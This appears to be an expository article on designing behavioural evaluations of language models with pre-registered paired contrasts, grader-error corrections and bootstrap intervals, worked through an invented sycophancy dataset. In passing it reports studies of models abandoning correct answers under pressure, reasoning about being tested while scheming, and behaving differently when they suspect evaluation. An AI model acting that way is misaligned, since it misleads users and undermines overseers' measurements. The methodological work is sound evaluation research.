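# Pre-registered paired contrasts for evaluating the behaviour of AI models

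## What a behavioural evaluation measures

A behavioural evaluation estimates how often a language model behaves in a particular way, such as flattering a user, refusing a harmless request, or dropping a correct answer because someone objected to it. Often the evaluator also wants to know whether a change in the situation alters that frequency, for example whether the model backs down more readily when the person objecting claims to be an expert. A paired contrast tests this by giving the model the same situations with and without the change and comparing how often the behaviour occurs. Pre-registration, which means filing a dated plan before any data exist, protects the comparison from choices that happen to suit the results.

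Pre-registration and paired contrasts both originated outside AI. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) argues that evaluations of language models are experiments, and that the people who run them have largely ignored knowledge from other sciences about how to plan and analyse experiments.

### Scenarios, responses and graders

The evaluator first writes scenarios, which are situations where the model could either show the behaviour or not. If the study tests the effect of a feature, each scenario has two versions that differ only in that feature. The evaluator gives each version to the model, usually several times, and records each output as one response. A grader (a person, a program or another model) then decides whether each response shows the behaviour. The behaviour rate is the share of responses that do. If 8 out of 20 responses show it, the rate is 0.4.

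*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or give in to them. The team assembled 200 questions and scripted a four-turn conversation around each. The user first asks the question without offering an opinion, then spends three turns pushing a particular answer, which is wrong wherever the question has a known answer. The wording of these pushes is identical in all 13 conditions, but 12 conditions add something before it, such as an appeal to authority or an expression of despair. The team had two models grade every reply, gave them the correct answer where one existed, and told them not to solve the problem themselves. The main measure was the share of conversations that ended with the tested model endorsing the user's answer, excluding those in which it had endorsed that answer before the pushing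 began.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that automates most of a behavioural evaluation. Models write the scenarios, play the user and score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the tested behaviour appears. A score of 7 or more counts as an occurrence.

Every rate depends on the grader, and graders make mistakes. In the study by Yang and colleagues, three human annotators checked a sample of 120 replies on which the two model graders agreed, and the human majority gave the same verdict on 118, which is unusually good. The model grader in *DelusionEval* (2026), a test for chatbot behaviour linked to users' delusions, had matched human labels 77.9% of the time in earlier work, with a kappa of 0.566 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect). A grader can also give different verdicts on the same replies.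 In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, one model grader was run four times over the same replies to 100 prompts and passed 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them.

### A tendency has no answer key

A higher score on a test of ability, such as a set of algebra problems, is better because it means more correct answers. A behaviour rate isn't scored against an answer key, so a higher rate is not necessarily better or worse. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, where a reckless system and an overly cautious one both choose badly.

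It is hard to tell whether a behavioural evaluation works, because nobody knows the true frequency of the behaviour in advance. Gupta and colleagues dealt with this by giving a model hidden instructions to behave oddly in some way and checking whether their tool scored it higher than the same model without the instructions. It did for nine oddities out of ten. The exception was self-promotion, where the team found from the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. Comparing two conditions can be informative even when neither rate means much alone, which is a good part of the case for building an evaluation around a difference.

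A model's ability still affects the measurement. On the hardest logic puzzles in their set, Yang and colleagues found that models gave in to the user in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and in 35.5% of those about puzzles they could not. Someone who saw only the pooled rate might conclude that the models had a strong tendency to defer to users, when most of the giving in happened on puzzles they could not reliably solve. To account for this, *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts a trial as true sycophancy only if the model answers correctly without pressure and then abandons that answer under pressure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead wrote easy questions, so that a failure would more likely come from the tendency being measured than from a lack of skill.

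### Why one prompt gives many responses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random in proportion to them. A setting with the name temperature controls how much the draw favours the leading candidates. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, then

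P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*LLMbench* (2026) explains that at any temperature above zero, the model samples from its distribution instead of always taking the most likely token. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, and 0.88 and 0.12 at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 1. One early token can greatly affect the rest of a reply. For example, a reply that opens with an apology will probably go on to a retraction.

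How far responses vary depends on the scenario. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and a model interpret words like "only", the model gave the same response every time in some conditions, even at a temperature of 1, because it assigned almost all the probability to that response. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), by contrast, 100 samples of each prompt produced 100 different texts, and the estimated rate of unsafe responses started near zero and settled only after a moderate number of samples. Gupta and colleagues, who ran each of their scenarios five times, saw the largest swings in scenarios with middling scores. The same pattern follows from simple probability. A model with an even chance of showing a behaviour will show it in 8 to 12 of 20 responses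 only about three times in four, whereas a model with no chance of showing it will produce a count of zero every time.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At zero, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. This removes the noise within each question but makes scores differ far more between questions. If the chances of success at a temperature of 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance across questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score.

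A model can give different responses to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. In an experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a model received one prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because servers process requests in batches whose size varies with demand. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and the tiny numerical differences that result can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a model's decision to refuse or comply with a request also changed between runs, 7.8% of the time at temperature zero and 19.4% of the time at a temperature of 1.

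Some recent models do not let developers set the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the model no longer supports the setting, and a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reproduces the error message that GPT-5 models return when a developer tries to set it. An evaluator of such a model has to accept the randomness and collect enough responses to average over it.

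### An invented study

The following study and its numbers are invented. The behaviour is giving up a correct answer. In each of 12 scenarios, the model has answered a factual question correctly and the user disagrees. Version B differs from version A only in that the user also claims to be a professor of the subject. The evaluator collects 20 responses to each version of each scenario, 480 in all. The table gives the behaviour rates.

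| Scenario (invented data) | Version A: user disagrees | Version B: user disagrees and claims to be a professor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.55 |

On average, the invented model gave up its correct answer in 40% of responses to plain disagreement and in 55% when the user claimed to be a professor, a mean difference of 15 percentage points. The difference varied a good deal between scenarios. In scenario 10 the rate rose from 10% to 60%, and in scenario 11 it fell.

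### Intervals, p-values and two kinds of analysis

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how precise the estimate is. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Yang and colleagues found that putting fallacious arguments before the user's push lowered the rate of giving in by 3.6 percentage points compared with plain repetition, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 5.1. The interval excludes zero, so an effect of zero fits the data badly.

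A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the feature has no effect. In the invented study, the rate rose in nine scenarios, fell in two and stayed the same in one. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each of the eleven changes, a split at least as lopsided as nine to two would occur about 6.5% of the time, so p is 0.065 on this crude count. A test that also used the sizes of the changes would give a different value. Many fields treat anything below 0.05 as statistically significant. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the feature has no effect.

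Both tools assume that the evaluator chose the analysis without being influenced by the data. An analysis is confirmatory if the evaluator fixed it before seeing the data, and exploratory if the data helped to shape it. Suppose the evaluator reads the table, notices the jump in scenario 10 and decides that the study was really about questions of that sort. The new idea may be right, but the same 12 scenarios cannot test it, because they suggested it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recommends that researchers declare in advance which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory, and treat exploratory findings as sources of hypotheses. The declaration can go into a pre-registration, which *PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) has evaluators place in a time-stamped repository before data collection starts. Evaluators can test a new idea on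 a frozen test split, which is a set of scenarios that they keep aside and score once.

### What the figure 0.15 leaves open

Something other than the claim to be a professor could have caused the difference between versions A and B. Version B might also be longer or sound more certain. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), for example, the plain condition states a wrong answer flatly, while one authority wording begins "As an expert in this field, I can confirm", which adds confirmation to the claim of expertise. Chance in the sampling of responses could also account for some of the difference. Studies disagree about the effect of authority. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports more sycophancy when the prompt carries an authority cue, whether or not the model's original answer was correct. In the study by Yang and colleagues, fallacious arguments, including appeals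 to authority, slightly lowered the rate when taken together.

Twelve scenarios are a small, deliberately chosen sample, so other scenarios might not show the same result. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as draws from a much larger population of possible questions, and people usually want to know about that population. The choice of questions can greatly change the result. Yang and colleagues saw models give in on 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts and 77.0% of those about personal choices. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the question "Are you sure?" made chat models drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording.

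The invented table would show the same 0.15 whether the professor was the only feature the evaluator tried or the best of 20. An evaluator who tries 20 features that do nothing, and tests each separately at the 0.05 threshold, has about a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Evaluators can easily try many variations with language models. Vaccaro ran a simulation of anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary first number on later estimates, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt wording and other defensible choices, and the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

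## Pairing: the same scenario in two versions

In the invented study, each scenario serves as its own comparison, because its two versions differ only in the claim to be a professor. Let A_i be the behaviour rate in version A of scenario i, and B_i the rate in version B. The scenario difference is

d_i = B_i − A_i

and the paired contrast is the mean of these differences over all n scenarios:

d̄ = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n) / n

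The difference is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for scenario 1 and 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 for scenario 11, and the twelve differences average 0.15. The estimand, the quantity the study sets out to estimate, is the average difference over the whole population of scenarios that these twelve represent. The mean of the differences always equals the difference between the means, here 0.55 − 0.40, so pairing changes the precision of the estimate but not its value.

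Social scientists used pairs to detect discrimination long before anyone tested language models. In a matched-pair audit, two testers with equivalent qualifications but different ethnic backgrounds apply for the same job or flat, and the researchers count how often only one of them gets an offer. Language researchers later developed contrast sets, in which they make a small edit to a test item that changes the correct answer, then check whether a model's answer changes too. Researchers can also use pairs to evaluate a model's behaviour without assuming that the response should stay the same, as in an audit, or change, as in a contrast set.

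### Two prompts or two models

An evaluator can give one model two versions of each prompt, as in the invented study, or give two models the same prompts. Miller derives his formulas for the second design. The arithmetic is the same for both, but the results mean different things. With one model and two versions of each prompt, the main worry is that the versions differ in more than the intended way. Two models given the same prompts may differ in size, training data and much else, so the evaluator cannot tell what caused a difference in their behaviour.

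Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, narrowed that gap by making the two models nearly identical. He trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He asked each copy the same questions, such as whether it would take more resources than its task needed. His baseline was a copy trained only on correct advice, because further training can change behaviour whatever its content. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, training on correct advice alone cut its refusals of harmful requests by 31 percentage points. If Kaplan had compared the harmful copies with the original model, he would have wrongly attributed some of that drop to the harmful advice.

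The two models also have to run with the same settings. With reasoning off, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice declined extra resources 30 percentage points less often than the baseline copy. With reasoning on, the gap was about 1 point.

### Why the difference is more precise

Some scenarios provoke the behaviour far more than others. In the invented study, the rate in version A ranges from 0 in scenario 2 to 0.9 in scenario 9. Most of that variation also appears in version B, where the rates for those two scenarios are 0.1 and 1.0. Subtracting one version's rate from the other's within each scenario removes the variation they share.

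The variance of a set of rates is the average squared distance from their mean. Write a for a scenario's distance from the mean in version A, and b for its distance in version B. The difference B − A then lies b − a from its own mean, and

(b − a)² = a² + b² − 2ab

The average of ab is the covariance, which is positive when scenarios with high rates in one version also tend to have high rates in the other. Averaging each term over scenarios gives

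Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

In the invented study, the variances are 0.0891 for version A and 0.0973 for version B, which add up to 0.1864. Subtracting twice the covariance, 0.1473, leaves 0.0391 as the variance of the differences, about a fifth of that sum. (The divisor in these calculations is 11 instead of 12, the usual adjustment for a sample.)

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the study with new scenarios. Miller's formula for the paired version uses only the differences:

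SE_paired = √[ Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

The squared deviations of the twelve differences sum to 0.43, so the standard error is √(0.43/(12 × 11)), or 0.057. If the evaluator had used twelve scenarios for version A and twelve unrelated ones for version B, there would be no covariance to subtract, and the standard error would be √(0.1864/12), or 0.125. The evaluator would then need about 57 scenarios for each version to reduce the standard error to 0.057.

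The added precision from pairing can change a study's conclusion. Miller's 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the invented study, it runs from 0.04 to 0.26 with pairing and from −0.09 to 0.39 without, so only the paired interval excludes zero. The multiplier of 1.96 is a little too small for only twelve scenarios, but the paired interval stays above zero even with a multiplier of 2.2.

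Evaluators often put a separate interval around each rate, which hides the gain. In the invented study those intervals are 0.23 to 0.57 for version A and 0.37 to 0.73 for version B. They overlap so much that a reader might conclude there was no difference. Miller recommends reporting the difference itself, its paired standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores. From the correlation, a reader can recover the paired standard error:

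SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r )

Here r is the correlation across scenarios, 0.79 in the invented study. If the two versions have equal variances, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (In his own example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller prints a reduction of one third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives 1/12.)

### When pairing gains little

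If the two sets of rates are uncorrelated, their covariance is zero and the paired standard error equals the unpaired one. This can happen if the tested feature changes the situation so much that a scenario's rate in one version doesn't help predict its rate in the other. If the correlation is negative, the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the right one to report for paired data.

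Pairing also helps little when the rates are near 0 or 1. If a model never gives up its answer in version A, the difference for every scenario equals the rate in version B, and there is no shared variation to remove. Extreme rates can also hide an effect. With reasoning on, Kaplan's baseline copy declined extra resources in about 97% of its answers, so he could barely have measured an improvement. He advises writing questions for which the model's baseline rate is not close to 0 or 1.

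Pairing also leaves the randomness of individual responses in place. The 20 responses to version A and the 20 to version B are separate draws, so their chance errors do not cancel. In six of Kaplan's comparisons between copies of a model, this randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability in the paired differences between single responses. Collecting more responses per version reduces this noise.

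Pairing has few drawbacks with language models. Seeing one version of a question may change how a person answers the other, but this can't happen with a model that is given each version in a fresh conversation.

### Building a pair

The evaluator starts from one text and changes one feature. In the invented study, version B adds a claim to be a professor, which both lengthens the message and gives the model information about the speaker. In a tighter pair, the user would write "I'm a resident of Bristol, and I think it's Venus" in version A and "I'm a professor of astronomy, and I think it's Venus" in version B. These messages have the same word count, structure and degree of confidence. However, they test what the title adds to an ordinary self-introduction, so the evaluator has to decide whether to study that or the effect of adding the whole sentence.

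In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) matched length this way when they tested whether models would reject engineering problems with impossible loads. They appended a sheet stating the physical limit in some runs and a neutral formatting note with the same number of words in others, so that extra text alone could not explain a difference. They call their possible and impossible problems "twins", but these are not pairs. Yang and Wang drew the two sets independently from the same generator, so no impossible beam has a possible counterpart whose result can be subtracted from its own.

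Even a one-word edit changes the wording as well as the attribute being tested, and a model may respond to the change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. Because the two rates are so close, the first figure alone does not show gender bias. They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. When they applied this method to an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method still detected clear gender bias when a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

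The medical figures count changes in either direction, whereas a paired contrast records whether each difference is positive or negative. If rewording raises the rate in some scenarios and lowers it in others, the effects largely cancel in the mean and mostly widen its standard error. If every scenario contains the same sentence, any peculiarity of that sentence pushes them all the same way, so the effects do not cancel. An evaluator can guard against this by writing several versions of the professor's claim and spreading them across the scenarios.

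When the model chooses between listed options, their order also matters because the model may favour the first one. If the wrong answer comes first in version B and second in version A, that preference will look like an effect of the tested feature. Swapping the order in half of each version's runs (10 of 20 in the invented study) balances out the preference.

Running conditions can differ between versions too. Kaplan found that his readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. An evaluator who runs all of version A on Monday and all of version B on Tuesday may pick up a similar difference, so mixing the two versions in one session is safer.

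Someone who doesn't know the hypothesis should then read the pairs in random order and list every difference they notice. A person who knows that the study is about professors will tend to notice the title and miss the more formal punctuation. A model can do a first pass. *Would this change your answer?*, a study of how well explanations predict a model's behaviour, used a model judge to flag edits that changed more than the intended feature, and about 90% of the claims (2026) passed the filter. The evaluator should repair or discard faulty pairs before collecting responses, since afterwards it is tempting to find fault with the pairs that contradicted the hypothesis.

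Comparing a version with itself is also useful. Kaplan had each of 40 model set-ups answer every question twice and compared the two samples, where the true difference is zero. On the questions about taking extra resources, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. This test checks the noise and the interval, but it cannot reveal a badly matched pair, because both halves are the same text.

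### A pair that was not quite minimal

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour. They measured how often each model did something, such as abandoning a correct answer, under many conditions. Then they asked the model to predict those rates and correlated its predictions with the measured rates. As a control, they asked the same models about "capable AI agents" in general. The models made better predictions when asked the general question than when asked about themselves, which suggests they were drawing on general knowledge of AI systems.

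But the two questions differed in more than their subject. The general one had an extra preamble and asked about 100 AI agents facing the same situation. Both also addressed the model as "you" when describing the situation, so a model answering the general question might still have been imagining itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the prompts to separate these features. The third-person descriptions did not use "you", gave the same facts in the same order and stayed within 15% of the original length. The table shows the average correlations across 48 combinations of model and evaluation when the models saw only a description of the situation.

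| Description of the situation | Subject of the question | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Second person ("you") | The model itself | 0.11 |
| Second person | AI systems in general | 0.19 |
| Third person | The model itself | 0.07 |
| Third person | AI systems in general | 0.06 |
| Second person, with the original preamble and 100 agents | AI systems in general | 0.18 |

The preamble and the 100 agents made almost no difference, since the general question scored 0.19 without them and 0.18 with them. When the description was in the second person, changing only the subject gave a contrast of −0.08 (95% interval −0.16 to −0.01), so asking about the model itself produced worse predictions. In the clean minimal pair, where the description was in the third person, the contrast was +0.01 (interval −0.06 to +0.08). These contrasts are differences between correlations rather than behaviour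 rates, but the pairing works the same way.

The clean pair is weaker evidence than it looks, because its two correlations, 0.07 and 0.06, are so close to zero that changing the subject could have little effect on them. The third-person rewrite had already reduced the correlation for the general question from 0.19 to 0.06, and Blandfort and Pawar call it a worse prompt rather than a purer one. The intervals for the two contrasts also overlap, so the results do not establish that the effect of the subject differs between the two descriptions. A second set of prompts, which showed the models the exact test questions, is more convincing because the clean pair's correlations were higher, at 0.37 and 0.38, and the contrast was still only −0.01, with an interval of −0.08 to +0.06.

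Changing the subject altered the models' answers, though an evaluator who looked only at the correlation would have missed this. In the clean pair without the test questions, the models predicted a rate of exactly zero in 75% of answers about themselves and 54% of answers about AI systems in general.

### When one version looks more like a test

Two versions can match in length and tone but differ in how artificial they seem. For example, a user who mentions being a professor in the middle of a trivia question may make the prompt look like a test. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, the paired contrast measures that reaction and the effect of the title together, without separating them.

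Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from evaluations and ordinary use, and had them classify each one by answering a few short questions. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript gets a more test-like score than a random real one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest. In an earlier benchmark, Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models acting as agents.

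A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unless prompted. Li and colleagues cite two cases from 2025 in which models did so unprompted. Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, and Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test and say nothing.

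Researchers disagree about how much this awareness changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) summarises the evidence. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested. In 2026, Aranguri and Bloom found that voiced awareness made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark, while Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect in open reasoning models.

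Kaplan directly compared two conditions in which the model showed very different awareness of being tested. He placed 100 medical exchanges in the conversation before each question. The model mentioned being tested on 39% of questions when the advice in those exchanges was correct and on 75% when it was harmful. It was almost equally willing to take extra resources in both conditions, which suggests that the awareness had little effect. But two effects could have cancelled out, if the harmful examples made the model behave worse and suspecting a test made it behave better. He counted the mentions of testing with a word list that he finalized after seeing the data, and he labels the counts exploratory.

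An evaluator can check whether one version looks more artificial by scoring both versions of every scenario with the method of Li and colleagues, in conversations separate from the study. A transcript's score is the share of questions on which a model classifies it as a test. If version B scores higher, the evaluator can make the professor's claim less abrupt or give the user in version A an equally abrupt introduction. The scores need more care when comparing two models, because Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variance in scores, with Claude's transcripts generally looking more like real use.

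Even if the two versions have equal scores, both may look like tests. The contrast may then fairly compare the model's behaviour under test without matching how it would behave with real users. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls cannot detect evaluation awareness, and that some frontier models may have shown so little bad behaviour because they recognised the test.

### When the grader makes mistakes

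A grader's sensitivity is the share of responses showing the behaviour that it correctly marks as such. Its specificity is the share of responses without the behaviour that it correctly clears. If the true behaviour rate is p, the grader reports

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

The first term comes from false alarms. If the grader is equally accurate on both versions, that term cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other, which leaves

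observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Suppose the true rates in the invented study are 0.40 and 0.55, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The measured rates will be 0.39 and 0.5175, a difference of 0.1275 instead of 0.15. If the grader does better than chance and has the same error rates on both versions, its errors shrink a difference but cannot create or reverse one on average.

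One of Kaplan's graders made errors of this kind. When he tested it on medical answers whose quality he already knew, it cleared every correct answer but caught only 77% of the harmful ones. With reasoning off, it marked as harmful 54% of the advice from the copy trained entirely on harmful answers and none of the advice from the baseline copy. If it made the same errors on this advice, the true difference was about 70 percentage points.

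Grading errors that differ between the versions are more dangerous. Suppose the title has no effect and the model gives up its answer in 40% of responses to either version. When it keeps its answer against a professor, it does so more politely, and the grader mistakes some of this politeness for giving the answer up. If specificity falls from 0.95 in version A to 0.85 in version B, the grader reports rates of 0.39 and 0.45. The study then shows an effect of 6 percentage points that does not exist, and collecting more responses will make it look more certain.

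Kaplan argues that a grader's blind spots cancel if they are the same before and after a change in the model. He cites his comparisons of a model with itself, which showed a difference of zero. Those comparisons cannot show whether the grader treats two different versions alike, because both samples came from the same version.

Blind grading removes one cause of unequal errors, the grader's knowledge of which version it is reading. The evaluator shuffles the responses, removes the version labels and shows the grader only what it needs. In the invented study, the grader sees the question, the correct answer and the model's final reply, but not the user's message. If the reply addresses the user as "Professor", the evaluator can substitute a neutral word in the grader's copy. To check the blinding, someone can try to guess the version from the masked replies. Blinding does not help with the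 polite refusals, because the politeness is in the reply.

Whoever checks the grader should also work blind. Yang and Wang gave a sample of replies to a second coder, a model from another family, which agreed with their automatic rule on 83 of 94. They had required at least 85% agreement on the replies that the rule classified as stating the design was impossible. Agreement on those replies was 32 of 38 (84%) under the strictest reading, which also checked the numbers the coder quoted, so they reported only partial support for the rule.

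To correct for a grader's errors, an evaluator has to estimate them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a method for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The evaluator estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its labels with people's labels on a small set of responses. The evaluator then uses the formula above to calculate what share of responses the grader would mark as failures if the model were exactly at the limit, and sets a stricter threshold to allow for uncertainty. For a limit of 25% and the grader in the invented study, that share is 26.25%. If the grader labels 10,000 responses and people label 100, marking 25 of them as failures, the model passes only if the grader marks less than about 22.2% as failures. Around 97% of the variance behind that safety margin comes from the 100 human labels, so running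 the grader on more responses would barely reduce the margin.

Feng and colleagues deal with a single rate. For a paired contrast, the evaluator needs the grader's error rates on each version, so people must label responses from both. This takes more labels than evaluators usually collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.85, people would have to label about 140 responses without the behaviour from each version. Kaplan's main check of his grader covered 60 replies in total. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer labels. It restricts the grader's error rates to a plausible range, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces a small bias. An extension lets the error rates differ between groups of responses, and an evaluator could treat the two versions as separate groups.

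## Bootstrap intervals over scenarios

The paired standard error in the invented study gives a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.26. That calculation uses a formula for the standard error of a mean and assumes that the mean varies according to a normal distribution. The bootstrap replaces both with brute force. A computer redraws the scenarios thousands of times and records how much the mean difference moves:

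1. Compute the scenario difference for each of the 12 scenarios.
2. Draw 12 scenarios at random from the 12, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some come up several times and others not at all.
3. Average the differences of the scenarios drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 averages.
5. Sort the averages and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which are the two ends of the interval.

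One draw might contain scenario 10 three times, scenarios 3 and 7 twice each, scenarios 1, 4, 5, 9 and 12 once each, and the other four not at all. Its average is 0.208, above the study's 0.15 mainly because scenario 10, which has the largest difference, counts three times. Over 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the averages run from about 0.04 to 0.26, matching the formula's interval to two decimal places.

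The bootstrap estimates how much the result would vary if the evaluator repeated the whole study many times with fresh scenarios. Those repeats would be too expensive, so the bootstrap treats the 12 scenarios as a stand-in for the population and resamples from them.

The computer has to draw both versions of a scenario together. If it drew 12 rates from version A and separately drew 12 from version B, it might compare the 0.9 of scenario 9 with the 0.1 of scenario 2. That would lose the precision gained by pairing and widen the interval to about −0.08 to 0.38. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) resampled complete pairs 2,000 times from 49 pairs of prompts, where each pair presented the same evidence with two different questions about cause and effect.

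Drawing more resamples only reduces the random error from resampling, so the only way to learn more about the population is to test more scenarios. With enough draws, the standard deviation of the resampled averages settles at √(0.43/144), or 0.055, which depends on the 12 differences. Each end of the interval typically moves by about 0.005 between runs with 1,000 draws, and by about 0.0015 with 10,000. Using a million draws would not change the interval at the precision normally reported.

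Redrawing the 20 responses within each version, as well as the scenarios, double-counts the random error from sampling those responses, because the observed rates already include it. In the invented study, this would raise the bootstrap standard error from 0.055 to 0.066.

### Why scenarios and not responses

The invented study has 480 responses, 240 for each version. An evaluator who treated them all as independent would calculate the standard error as

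√(0.40 × 0.60/240 + 0.55 × 0.45/240) = 0.045

and report an interval of 0.06 to 0.24. This is narrower than the interval over scenarios, whose standard error is 0.057, but the gap would be much larger if two mistakes did not partly offset each other. Treating the responses as independent makes the standard error too small, and ignoring the pairs makes it too large. The first mistake is easier to see in version A alone. The pooled responses give a standard error of 0.032 for the rate of 0.40, while the variation between scenarios gives 0.086, which is 2.7 times as large. Anthropic reports a similar problem in popular evaluations with related questions, where standard errors that allow for the grouping can be over three times the naive ones.

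Responses to the same scenario resemble one another. The model gave up its answer in 18 of 20 responses to scenario 9, and a 21st would add little information about other scenarios. If the evaluator collected 2,000 responses per version instead of 20 and the rates stayed the same, the pooled standard error would fall to 0.0045 and the interval would shrink to 0.14 to 0.16. But the professor's title lowered the rate in two of the 12 scenarios, and the evaluator cannot learn how often that would happen in other scenarios by collecting more responses to the same 12.

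Psychologists have argued over this point for half a century. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised how his colleagues analysed experiments on words. Suppose 30 people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. If the analysis treats only the people as a sample, it supports the claim that other people would read these nouns faster than these verbs. It doesn't support a claim about nouns and verbs in general, because another 20 of each might reverse the result. In statistical terms, the analysis treats the words as fixed (the only words of interest), but a general claim requires treating them as random (a sample from a larger set).

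In a behavioural evaluation, the scenarios correspond to the words, and the repeated responses correspond to the people. The claim "This model defers to professors" is about a kind of situation, so to support it the evaluator has to treat the tested situations as a sample of that kind and use an interval that reflects how much the results vary between them.

### When the list itself is the target

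Sometimes the tested scenarios are the only ones of interest. A company may have agreed with a customer that a model must pass a specific list of 12 scenarios, or a developer may run the same list after every update to check for changes. Clark's objection doesn't apply in these cases, because nobody is generalising to other scenarios.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all questions similar to those in the set. The distinction works equally well for a difference in behaviour rates. The table applies it to the invented study, with 1.96 standard errors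 on either side of the estimate in every row.

| What the analysis treats as random (invented data) | What the interval describes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses within each version of each scenario | The effect in these 12 scenarios | 0.037 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| All 480 responses, ignoring scenarios | Neither target | 0.045 | 0.06 to 0.24 |
| Scenarios | The average effect in scenarios of this kind | 0.057 | 0.04 to 0.26 |

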